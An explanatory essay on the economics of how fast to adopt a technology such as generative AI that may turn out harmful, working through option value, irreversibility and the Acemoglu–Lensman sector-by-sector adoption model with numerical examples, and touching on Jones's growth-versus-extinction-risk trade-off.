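# How fast to adopt a powerful technology that may prove disastrous

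## The choice between adopting now, later or step by step

Economists call a technology transformative if most sectors of an economy can use it and it raises the growth rate of output as well as its level. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, is the current candidate. Such a technology could make every sector richer, but it could also do great harm, for example by flooding politics with disinformation or helping attackers disrupt production. A society has to decide how fast to adopt the technology before anyone can be sure which will happen.

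When some AI experts were calling for a pause in 2023, Acemoglu and Lensman noted in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that economists had done little work on whether slowing a promising technology ever makes sense, and offered a model of the problem. Much of the difficulty comes from uses that people cannot undo. If a society could drop a harmful technology as soon as it discovered the harm, it would risk little by trying it. But secondary schools that adopt chatbots, to take Acemoglu and Lensman's example, may be unable to remove them even if it becomes clear that pupils learn less.

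### Belief, hazard rate, discounting and irreversibility

In these models, the belief is the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind. People revise it as evidence comes in, and it drifts down as long as no disaster occurs. For long stretches, the absence of a disaster is the only evidence. A disaster reveals that the technology is harmful, and every sector still using it then suffers damages.

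How quickly the belief that a technology is harmful changes while no disaster occurs depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster arrives now, given that it is coming and has not arrived yet. Imagine 100 technologies, of which 20 are harmful, with a hazard rate of 5 percent a year. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) starts from the same two figures in its published illustration. After a year, roughly one of the 20 harmful technologies has caused a disaster. Of the 99 that have not, 19 are harmful, so a year without a disaster lowers the probability that any one of them is harmful only slightly, from 20 percent to about 19.2 percent. For someone who does not know which kind of technology she has, the chance of a disaster in the first year is lower than the hazard rate, at 5 percent of 20 percent, or about 1 percent.

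Discounting means marking down future gains and losses by a fixed rate each year. At 4 percent, a gain of 100 one year from now counts as about 96 today. Discounting matters to the timing of adoption because a society that waits also postpones any benefits from the technology.

In the models, irreversibility is the probability that a sector already using the technology cannot return to the old one after a disaster. It ranges from zero, where every adopter can return, to one, where none can.

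### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and loses 30 in each if it is harmful. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe. At the end of the first period, everyone learns the truth, whether or not anyone has used the technology. There is no discounting, and the old technology yields zero.

A society that adopts at once and cannot go back expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in each of the two periods, or 4 in all, which is better than never adopting. A society that waits gets nothing in the first period and then adopts only if the technology has proved safe, so it expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. It gives up an expected gain of 2 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 6 in the second.

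If the society can reverse adoption, the ranking changes. Adopting now brings an expected 2 in the first period. The society then keeps the technology if it is safe and drops it if it is not, which adds an expected 8, for a total of 10.

| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully, no way back | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adopt half, no way back | 1 | 5 | 6 |
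| Wait | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Adopt fully, with a way back | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The case for waiting therefore depends more on irreversibility than on danger itself, since the technology is equally dangerous in every row. Waiting can be better even when irreversibility is uncertain. If there is some probability that adopters will be unable to reverse their decision, early adoption is worth 10 minus 6 times that probability, and waiting is better once the probability exceeds one third.

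Waiting remains the better choice even for a fairly impatient society, unless it counts gains in the second period at less than a third of their face value. The result is more sensitive to the chance of harm. Irreversible adoption beats waiting if that chance is below one in seven, and is worse than never adopting if it is above one in four. Between those two figures, the technology passes an ordinary test of expected costs and benefits, but the society should still wait.

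The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. If nobody learned anything between the two periods, a society that waited would face the same gamble with one period fewer to benefit from the technology. Its expected payoff would be 2, compared with 4 from adopting immediately.

### Option value

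Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed the idea for decisions about land long before anyone applied it to AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of pollution treated uncertain damages as certain. They concluded that in certain important cases, uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefits of an activity, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict it.

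Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a forest that its owner could clear for mining. Clearing a unit of forest now brings a net benefit B₀. Later, with probability p, the forest turns out to be worth more standing, and having cleared it then means a loss, a negative benefit Bₓ. If the owner could restore the forest, she should clear it whenever B₀ is above zero. If she cannot, the condition becomes

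B₀ + pBₓ/(1 + r) > 0,

where r is the discount rate. The second term is negative, so the benefit today has to clear a higher bar, and the height of the bar is the option value of the standing forest. With the numbers of the two-period example, B₀ is 2, p is 0.2, Bₓ is −30 and r is zero. The bar stands at 6 and the benefit is only 2.

The owner in Dasgupta's version is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about average outcomes. She still holds back from clearing the forest, because once it is cleared she can no longer act on what she is about to learn. Dislike of risk is a separate reason for delay.

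Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a parallel result the same year. His case was a ring road around Paris with public forests in its way. Henry showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal. In the example above, that planner would see an average return of 2 in each period and build at once.

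Option value increases the immediate benefit needed to justify acting now, but it does not rule out acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrate its size with a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant might help breeders produce a cheaper crop, and clearing the land for development would have destroyed it. In their partly hypothetical calculation, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it, yet the option value is still $0.328 billion. A planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored the prospect of new information would develop it for any immediate advantage.

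Two measures with nearly the same name give different numbers for the same problem. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes them. The quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 8 with learning and 2 without, so the quasi-option value is 6. The option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck took from finance is the difference between the best plan when waiting is possible, worth 8, and the best plan when the choice is now or never, worth 4. This difference of 4 is the net gain from waiting. Both measures lead to the same decision if applied properly, but quoting the quasi-option value as the benefit of delay overstates that benefit, because it does not subtract the 2 that society forgoes in the first period.

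Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, later used the same link between irreversibility and future information to examine when economic theory supports the precautionary principle. The theory does not always support it. Fisher and Hanemann proved only for all-or-nothing choices that the prospect of learning makes early development less likely, and when the benefits are more complex, better information can also favour bolder action.

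### Why a middle course needs a further reason

The example doesn't support adopting a little of a technology that may be wonderful or terrible, though many people would be inclined to do so. If the society adopts the technology irreversibly in half of the economy, it expects a gain of 1 in the first period. In the second period, it extends the technology everywhere if it is safe, which is worth 8 on average, but remains stuck with half of the harm if it is not, an average loss of 3. The total is 6, halfway between the totals for adopting everywhere now and for waiting.

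The same holds for any other fraction. Each additional one percent of the economy that adopts early brings an expected gain of 0.02 at first and an expected loss of 0.06 afterwards, so if adopting in the first one percent is a mistake, adopting in the fiftieth is too. If the society can go back, each additional one percent is a gain and it should adopt everywhere. Fisher and Hanemann note that in their own model the best choice is always to develop none of the land or all of it, because they assume that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed.

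Gradual adoption therefore requires a further assumption. For example, the first uses of a technology may be worth more than later ones, or a society may learn about harm only by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman base their model mainly on the assumption that sectors differ in how much damage their use of the technology could do.

In the two-period example, suppose every sector gains 10 a period if the technology is safe, but the loss per period if it is harmful ranges evenly from 10 in the mildest sector to 50 in the worst. The average loss is still 30. A sector with a loss of 10 expects 12 from adopting irreversibly at once and 8 from waiting, so it should adopt. A sector with a loss of 50 expects −4 from adopting at once, so it should wait. Adopting at once is better for sectors with a loss below 20, which make up a quarter of the total. If they adopt now and the rest wait to learn whether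 the technology is safe, the economy as a whole expects 8.5, compared with 8 if every sector waits and 4 if every sector adopts. Partial adoption is now the best policy for the economy, although each individual sector still chooses between adopting fully and not at all.

Which sectors adopt first matters a good deal. If the quarter of sectors with the largest potential losses adopted early and the rest waited, the expected total would fall to 5.5, which is worse than if every sector had waited.

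The dividing line also depends on the believed chance of harm. If that chance were 10 percent instead of 20, the line would be at a loss of 45, and seven-eighths of the sectors would adopt immediately. The example has only two steps because the truth comes out all at once. If evidence comes in slowly and the believed chance of harm falls bit by bit, sectors adopt one after another, starting with the least dangerous, and the economy as a whole adopts gradually.

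### From forests to transformative technologies

The published paper by Acemoglu and Lensman does not cite Arrow and Fisher or Henry, but its logic is recognisably the same as theirs. A risk-neutral planner holds back from something irreversible because more information will become available over time. The most similar work that Acemoglu and Lensman name is the growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which weigh faster growth against the risk of human extinction. Neither model includes learning about the risk or deals with the speed of adoption across sectors. In the first version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman wrote that they knew of no other work that incorporated these features.

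Acemoglu and Lensman mostly add change over time to the older argument. The forest owner in Dasgupta's version waits for a known date on which she will learn everything. In the new model, a disaster may strike at a random time or never, and until one does, the planner has to judge the risk from the fact that none has happened yet. The technology also keeps improving, so what she gives up by waiting changes from year to year. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the potential damage grows in step with the technology's quality, reasoning that better capabilities do more harm in the wrong hands. A better language model, for instance, writes more persuasive disinformation. Clearing a forest is certain to be irreversible, but in the new model each sector has only some probability of being unable to go back.

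Their main finding in 2023 was that the best path is gradual and convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. In the journal version, published in September 2024, they softened this to "typically convex". They also called the work a first attempt and asked readers to treat its conclusions with caution because they depend on the assumptions.

Acemoglu and Lensman share one of those assumptions with the older literature. Fisher and Hanemann suppose that the planner learns just as much about the value of the wild land whether or not she develops it, since the knowledge comes from research on the species that live there. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise assume that evidence about harm arrives at the same pace however many sectors use the technology. They defend this as a reasonable simplification because people can come to recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption.

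## A rule for adopting sector by sector

### Two technologies, many sectors

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one. The sectors form a continuum, so the share using the new technology can take any value from zero to one. The quality of the old technology, Q_O, grows at the rate g_O, and the quality of the new one, Q_N, grows at the faster rate g_N. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

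If the technology is harmful, a disaster eventually occurs. From then on, each sector still using the technology causes damage of δQ_N a year, where δ varies by sector. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in the same units as output, even for harms such as mass unemployment. Irreversibility, η, is the probability that an adopting sector gets stuck with the technology. Sectors get stuck independently of one another, so if η is one half, half of the adopting sectors cannot return to the old technology.

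In the main version of the model, δ is at least as large as α in every sector. After a disaster, the harm from a sector using the technology is therefore at least as large as the sector's output, so every sector that can stop using the technology should do so.

An imaginary planner acting for the whole of society chooses the technology in each sector. She is risk-neutral and adds up output minus damage over all future years, discounted at the rate ρ. This rate must be higher than g_N, because otherwise the benefits would grow at least as fast as discounting shrinks them, and the sum would be infinite.

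### How the belief falls while nothing happens

The planner starts with a belief μ that the technology is harmful. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 technologies are harmful, and the hazard rate λ is 5 percent a year. After 20 years, about 37 percent of the harmful ones, or 7.4 of them, have not caused a disaster. Adding the 80 safe ones gives 87.4 technologies that have caused no disaster, of which 8.4 percent are harmful.

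The same reasoning over a very short time dt gives the general formula. A harmful technology gets through that time without a disaster with probability 1 − λdt, and a safe one always does. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a quiet interval is

μ(t + dt) = μ(1 − λdt)/(1 − μλdt).

Subtracting μ from both sides, dividing by dt and letting dt shrink to zero leaves

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The belief starts at 20 percent and falls to about 13 percent after 10 quiet years, 8 percent after 20, 5 percent after 30 and 3 percent after 40. The first decade lowers it by seven percentage points and the fourth by only two. The odds, meaning the ratio of harmful to safe technologies, start at one to four and halve every 14 years.

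The idea that no news is good news comes from an older theory of experiments with unreliable equipment. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787. In the simplest version of their theory, a good machine never fails, so users grow steadily more confident until a single breakdown proves the machine bad. Keller and Rady also study machines that occasionally fail even when they are good, so that one breakdown lowers users' confidence without proving the machine bad. Acemoglu and Lensman use the simple version. Their planner never sees a near miss or a worrying test result, so her belief that the technology is bad can only drift down or jump to certainty.

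A second difference is that an airline learns about a battery by flying with it, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns just as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, class the planner's kind of learning as learning by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning", as if researchers could discover the harm in a laboratory before anyone adopted the technology. The disaster can therefore strike while no sector is using the technology, in which case the planner learns that the technology is dangerous without suffering any damage.

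### This year's gain against the risk of getting stuck

Using the new technology for one more year in a single sector produces αQ_N − Q_O in extra output. The risk is that the disaster comes that year, with probability of about μλ, and that the sector then cannot go back, with probability η.

To value the loss, the planner compares two futures. A stream of income that grows at a rate g, discounted at ρ, is worth its first-year amount divided by ρ − g. A sector that goes back to the old technology is therefore worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O). A stuck sector produces αQ_N and does damage of δQ_N every year, so it is worth (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N), which is zero or negative. The planner should use the new technology in the sector if

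αQ_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The first term in the brackets is the old technology's output, which a stuck sector can never produce again. The second is the net harm the sector goes on doing.

This condition does not depend on what the planner expects to learn later, so she would apply the same rule even if she expected her belief to stay at 20 percent forever. Before a disaster, she can drop the technology at any time without loss, and using it does not change how fast she learns. This year's choice therefore affects next year's options only if the disaster comes this year.

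Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption is optimal because it "enables greater learning", but in their model the pace of adoption has no effect on learning. A gradual rollout keeps the technology out of the more dangerous sectors while learning continues regardless. This is still option value, applied one moment at a time. By waiting a moment, the planner keeps open the choice of whether to adopt in case bad news arrives in that moment.

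### The damage threshold

If α and η are the same in all sectors, only δ distinguishes one sector from another, and the condition turns into a cut-off. Dividing by Q_N, and writing q for the quality gap, so that Q_O/Q_N equals e^(−q), the planner should use the technology in every sector where δ is below

L = α + (ρ − g_N)[(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)].

L is the damage threshold, the largest potential damage at which a sector should already be using the new technology.

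The formula's numerator, α − e^(−q), is the gain from using the technology for a year, as a fraction of the new technology's quality. Dividing it by μλη, the yearly chance of getting stuck, gives the largest loss that the gain can justify. If the gain is 10 percent and the chance of getting stuck is one in a thousand, the gain justifies risking a loss worth up to 100 years of output. Subtracting e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O) removes the part of the loss that is forgone output from the old technology, which leaves the net harm that the planner can tolerate, as a lump sum. Multiplying by ρ − g_N turns the lump sum into a yearly amount, and adding α accounts for what a stuck sector still produces.

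The threshold rises as the belief falls and as the quality gap widens, so sectors adopt in order of their damages, starting with the mildest. The threshold depends on belief, hazard rate and irreversibility only through their product. At any given moment, a 20 percent belief with half of the sectors stuck therefore calls for the same caution as a 10 percent belief with all of them stuck. The two cases diverge over time because years without a disaster lower the belief but don't change irreversibility.

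### The path with numbers

In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent and growth at 2 percent under the old technology and 2.6 percent under the new one. Half of the adopting sectors get stuck after a disaster. The productivity parameter α is 1, and damages are spread evenly between 1 and 5 times what a sector produces with the new technology. The two technologies start with equal quality, so q is zero in year 0. As before, the initial belief is 20 percent and the hazard rate is 5 percent a year.

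Consider a sector with damages of 3 in year 20, and count the old technology's current output as 1. The new technology would produce 1.13, a gain of 0.13. A sector that can go back is worth 50 and a stuck one is worth −161, so getting stuck lowers its value by 211. The chance of that is about 0.21 percent a year, which makes the expected loss 0.44. This is more than three times the gain, so the sector should wait. By year 40, the gain has grown to 0.27. The loss from getting stuck has also grown, to 232, but its yearly chance has fallen to 0.08 percent. The expected loss is now 0.19, less than the gain, so the sector should be using the technology by then. It breaks even in year 35.

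Repeating the calculation for every sector gives the whole path, on condition that no disaster has occurred.

| Year | Belief that the technology is harmful | Lead of the new technology over the old | Damage threshold | Share of sectors using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0.30 | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 6% | 0.59 | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 13% | 1.13 | 3% |
| 30 | 5% | 20% | 2.16 | 29% |
| 40 | 3% | 27% | 4.10 | 78% |

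No sector has damages below 1, so none adopts the technology until the threshold reaches 1, shortly after year 18. Half have adopted it by year 35 and all by year 43. In Acemoglu and Lensman's other case, where growth under the new technology is 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

A damaging surprise is unlikely on this path. Of the 20 percent chance that a disaster ever comes, 12 points fall before the first sector adopts, 6 during the rollout and only 2 after it is complete. The planner would therefore discover most harmful technologies while nobody was using them, which is possible only because the planner learns by waiting.

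If the disaster struck just after year 43, however, half of the sectors would be stuck, and each year they would cause damage equal to about 1.7 times the economy's annual output. The model allows this because it puts no lower limit on welfare and the planner is risk-neutral.

The adoption dates in the table depend on both the new technology's improving quality and the planner's falling belief that it is harmful. If the belief stayed at 20 percent, the first sector would adopt in year 37, and the 30 percent of sectors with the highest damages would never adopt, however much the technology improved. Irreversibility also changes the dates considerably. If a quarter of sectors got stuck instead of half, adoption would run from year 12 to year 34. If all of them got stuck, it would run from year 25 to year 53. With no irreversibility, every sector should switch as soon as the new technology surpasses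 the old one in quality, even if the planner is almost sure it is harmful.

### Why adoption usually speeds up

The path is convex. Adoption takes 17 years to reach the first half of the sectors and 8 years to reach the second, so it speeds up even though the belief falls more and more slowly over the same period.

The threshold depends on the inverse of the belief, 1/μ, because the planner divides the gain by the chance of getting stuck. If the belief starts at 20 percent, 1/μ equals 1 + 4e^(0.05t), which grows almost exponentially. A sector with twice the net harm can adopt only when the belief is roughly half as high. Once the belief is low, it halves about every 14 years, so the damages the planner can tolerate double in about the same time.

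A large growth advantage can make the early part of the curve concave. If the new technology improves much faster than the old one, it gains most of its advantage within a few years, and further improvement adds little to the case for using it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the threshold accelerates as long as g_N − g_O is below a limit that rises without bound over time. In the illustration, this limit starts at 6.4 percentage points. Growth must stay below the discount rate, which already keeps the advantage under 2 points, so the curve is convex from the beginning. The 2023 working paper reversed the condition, stating that convexity requires a growth advantage above the limit, but the algebra supports the published version.

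Convexity also depends on how damages are distributed, and the argument is weaker on this point. The proof concerns the threshold, and it carries over to the share of sectors only if damages are evenly spread between the lowest and the highest. Acemoglu and Lensman justify the even spread by numbering the sectors in order of damage, but this makes only the ranks evenly spaced, and the gaps between damages can still be uneven.

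Suppose instead that damages still range from 1 to 5 but mild sectors are more common, with as many sectors between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. Adoption still starts in year 18 and ends in year 43, but the share of sectors that have adopted now rises steadily by about 4 points a year, from 28 percent in year 25 to 48 percent in year 30, 68 percent in year 35 and 88 percent in year 40. If mild sectors were even more common, adoption would slow down over time.

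Another exception arises when sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology but not in how much harm they could do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Online Appendix*, hold damages constant across sectors and let the gain, α, vary. The planner starts with the sectors that gain most and works downwards. In the earlier case, the damage she tolerated was roughly proportional to the inverse of the belief. Here, the gain she requires is roughly proportional to the belief itself. As the belief falls in smaller and smaller steps, so does the required gain, and adoption slows down.

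Suppose damages are 3 in every sector, both technologies start at the same quality and grow at 2 percent, and the other figures stay the same. At the start, a sector has to produce 60 percent more with the new technology than with the old one to justify the risk. The required gain falls to 42 percent after 10 years, 29 percent after 20, 19 percent after 30 and 12 percent after 40. If the sectors' gains are spread evenly from zero to 60 percent, adoption follows a concave curve, with 29 percent of sectors adopting the technology in the first decade and a further 11 percent in the fourth.

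Real sectors differ in both respects, as well as in how easily they could reverse adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show that each sector then has its own damage threshold and that gradual adoption remains optimal. The shape of the overall adoption curve depends on which differences are larger. Economists don't usually observe a convex path when people adopt innovations voluntarily. *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (2024) describes S-shaped and concave curves as two commonly documented patterns and shows that differences in how people learn could explain both.

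### How much of the early wait is caution

Much of the 18-year wait before the first adoption is due to the starting point rather than to how dangerous the technology is. In year 0 the new technology is no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from using it and any risk is reason enough to wait. Even if the initial belief were 2 percent instead of 20, the first sector would still wait three and a half years.

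To separate delay caused by danger from delay caused by having nothing to gain, suppose the new technology starts with a quality gap of 0.3, a lead of about 35 percent, with everything else unchanged. The threshold in year 0 is then 1.2, and 5 percent of sectors should adopt at once. The share rises to 20 percent after 10 years, 46 percent after 20 and 90 percent after 30, and adoption is complete near year 32. The long initial pause disappears, but the most harmful sectors still wait for three decades because of the danger.

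The assumption that no sector's damages are below its output also prolongs the pause. Acemoglu and Lensman let damages range from 0 to 5 in an appendix variant. With equal starting quality and growth of 2.6 percent, the sectors with the lowest damages then start using the technology almost immediately, and about 11 percent of all sectors use it by year 10.

The starting gap also affects how much the delay is worth. Values here are in units of one year of the old technology's initial output. Staying with the old technology forever is worth 50 in present value. If both technologies start at equal quality, a new technology known to be safe would add 21.4. With the danger, adopting everywhere in year 0 adds 2.7 and the planner's path adds 13.9, so immediate adoption gives up four-fifths of the possible gain. With the head start of 0.3, immediate adoption adds 19.9 and the planner's path adds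 27.7, so immediate adoption achieves 72 percent of the planner's gain.

Waiting gives up so little in the first case because most of the benefits come far in the future. A lead that grows by 0.6 percent a year stays small for decades, and 88 percent of the value of a safe technology comes after year 35.

In this calibration, letting the mild sectors adopt first is optimal, but only slightly better than adopting across the whole economy on the best single date. With equal starting quality, that date is year 35, which adds 13.7, against 13.9 for the full sequence. With the head start, it is year 21, which adds 26.9, against 27.7 for the full sequence.

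The date can be far off without losing much of the gain, though mainly if it is too late. With equal starting quality, a common date of year 60 still adds 12.4 and year 18 adds 12.2, but year 10 adds only 9.5.

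## When faster improvement calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster improvement in a technology can call for slower adoption. In their illustration, raising the new technology's growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percent a year, with nothing else changed, delays full adoption from year 43 to year 59.

| Year | Share of sectors using it, growth of 2.6% | Share of sectors using it, growth of 3.8% |
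|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-improving technology starts earlier, in year 9 instead of year 18, because it soon has a useful lead over the old technology. By year 10 that lead is 20 percent, compared with 6 percent in the slower case. The two adoption paths cross shortly before year 22, when about 7 percent of sectors have adopted, and after that the faster-improving technology spreads more slowly than the other.

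### Why the better technology spreads more slowly

The sector with damages of 3 in year 40 is again the example, and the amounts below are multiples of the old technology's current output. With growth of 2.6 percent, the new technology adds 0.27 a year against an expected loss of 0.19, so the sector should already be using it. With growth of 3.8 percent, it adds 1.05 a year, almost four times as much. But the loss from getting stuck rises ninefold, from 232 to about 2,100, while its yearly chance stays at 0.08 percent. The expected loss rises to 1.72 a year, which is more than the technology adds, so the sector should wait.

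Part of this increase comes from the assumption that damage grows in step with the technology's quality. By year 40, the technology is 62 percent better in the fast case than in the slow one, so a stuck sector does 62 percent more harm straight away. The larger part comes from harm in later years. Discounted at 4 percent, harm that grows by 2.6 percent a year adds up to 71 times its first-year amount, while harm that grows by 3.8 percent a year adds up to 500 times that amount.

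Faster growth also reduces the share of the technology's total benefits that is lost by delaying. If everyone knew the technology was safe, keeping the old one until year 59 would forgo 26 percent of the benefits with growth of 2.6 percent, but only 5 percent with growth of 3.8 percent. A planner who waits loses only the gains from the years she waits, while a sector that gets stuck loses in every year after the disaster, and with fast growth those later years account for nearly all of the benefits.

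### Growth close to the discount rate

The reversal appears only when the growth rate is not far below the discount rate of 4 percent.

| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.0% | year 13 | year 32 | year 41 |
| 3.5% | year 10 | year 36 | year 46 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |
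| 3.9% | year 9 | year 58 | year 70 |

Faster growth brings every date forward until growth reaches about 3 percent. Full adoption comes later than in the 2.6 percent case only if growth exceeds about 3.3 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that for every growth rate there is a date after which slightly faster growth would reduce adoption, and that this date comes earlier the higher the rate. The formula in their appendix puts it near year 10 for the higher of their two growth rates, 3.8 percent, and near year 250 for the lower, 2.6 percent. At the lower rate the theorem has no practical effect, because the last sector adopts two centuries before that date.

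As growth approaches the discount rate, adoption by any given date falls to zero. This year's gain from using the technology stays finite, but the loss from getting stuck with it grows without limit in every sector where damage exceeds output. The damage threshold therefore falls towards 1, the damage level of the mildest sector. With growth of 3.99 percent, full adoption takes 113 years. Acemoglu and Lensman reason that at such growth rates the benefits of a safe technology are almost infinite whether or not society waits, so avoiding a disaster takes precedence.

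The discount rate matters as much as the growth rate. If the discount rate were 5 percent instead of 4, the last sector would adopt in year 36 with growth of 2.6 percent and in year 32 with growth of 3.8 percent. Faster growth would then lead to earlier adoption, as one would ordinarily expect, and the paradox would disappear. Economists disagree about the right discount rate by more than one percentage point.

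At 3.8 percent growth, half the value of a safe technology comes after year 399, and half the harm from a stuck sector comes more than 346 years after the disaster. To justify delaying adoption on these grounds, a planner would have to trust the model's growth rates to hold for centuries.

She would also have to believe that the technology keeps improving after the disaster, and that stuck sectors do more harm as it improves. Acemoglu and Lensman build this into their calculation without discussing it. But a society that had just discovered that a technology was harmful might well stop developing it. If quality in the stuck sectors stopped improving on the day of the disaster, the growth rate would affect the loss only through the quality already reached. Every sector would then adopt by year 32 with growth of 2.6 percent and by year 19 with growth of 3.8 percent.

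The model works only when growth is below the discount rate, so it can't cover the whole range of forecasts for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a 2023 forecast by Chui and colleagues that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to US growth. They used 0.6 and 1.8 points. Adding 3.6 points would bring growth to 5.6 percent, for which their formula gives no answer.

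### Harm that does not grow with the technology

In their 2023 abstract, Acemoglu and Lensman said that faster growth slows adoption if damages are proportional to the technology's productivity gains. The published version also requires the damages to be large.

In an appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman drop proportionality and make the damage from each sector a fixed sum, ranging from 1 to 5 times the sector's initial output. After a disaster, even a stuck sector eventually produces enough to outweigh its damage, and the planner would then choose the new technology there anyway. Getting stuck is harmful only until that point, which comes sooner when the technology improves faster. Under this assumption, every sector should adopt by year 21 with growth of 2.6 percent and by year 10 with growth of 3.8 percent.

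Faster growth also speeds adoption if damage is proportional but smaller than the sector's output. A stuck sector then does more good than harm in absolute terms, and the loss is again temporary. In the variant where damages range from 0 to 5, about 11 percent of sectors use the technology by year 10 when growth is 2.6 percent, and about 20 percent do when growth is 3.8 percent. Some delay can remain optimal for sectors with damage below output even as growth approaches the discount rate, if the new technology starts with little or no lead.

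Nobody knows in advance which of these cases applies to a given use of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman note that any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small, because the planner can keep using the technology if the damage turns out to be small but needs to be able to stop using it if the damage turns out to be large.

They argue that many of the feared harms of generative AI grow with its capabilities, and give disinformation as their example. A model that programs better can likewise help attackers disrupt more of the economy. Experts who worry about human extinction generally worry about systems far more capable than today's.

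The argument is less convincing for harms that depend mainly on how many people use a technology. If pupils learn less because a chatbot does their homework, a mediocre chatbot may do nearly as much damage as an excellent one. Acemoglu and Lensman write that misuse involving discrimination or privacy depends on market structure and other regulation. Some harms also have a ceiling. An attack that shuts down a power grid does about the same damage however capable the software behind it. Greater capability would make such an attack more likely, which in the model would mean a higher hazard rate rather than larger damages. The same improvements also help the people who defend the grid.

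Damage could also grow faster than output. The economist Charles Jones describes production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the result. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that weak links delay the large gains from AI, because the economy must first automate nearly all of them. But he says they may also speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his view as very rapid growth in capabilities with only modest effects on total economic growth in the medium term.

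Acemoglu and Lensman use a single measure of quality for both output and damage, so potential damage cannot grow faster than output in their model. If output from the new technology grew by 2.6 percent a year and potential damage by 3.8 percent, no sector should adopt before about year 60, and the last should wait until about year 94. This gap in growth rates is a stronger reason for delay than the growth paradox, since people would face the damage of a faster-improving technology with only the gains of a slower-improving one.

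### Risk aversion and the danger of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk-neutral. She values an extra unit of output equally whether society is poor or rich, which is why fast growth makes the distant future so important to her. Most economists instead assume that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly its value declines. At zero, as with this planner, it does not decline. At one, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare (logarithmic utility). Above one, welfare approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

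Such curvature removes the limit on growth rates. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the general condition for welfare to remain finite,

ρ > (1 − θ)g,

where θ is the coefficient and g the growth rate. At a coefficient of zero, this is Acemoglu and Lensman's requirement that growth stay below the discount rate. At one or above, any positive discount rate will do.

Jones studied how curvature affects the trade-off between growth and extinction risk in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In the working paper's first model, each year that society runs AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should switch AI off when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. Jones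 puts the value of a year of life in the United States today at about 6.

With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer. It reaches the target of 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With a coefficient of 2, it reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57 percent, so society should switch off the AI after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the target falls to 5, which is below the current value of life, and society should never switch on the AI in either case.

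In this model, there is no growth without AI, which makes the gamble look better than it is. In an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) added growth of 2 percent a year after the AI is turned off, which in one case cut the best period of use from 37 years to 15.

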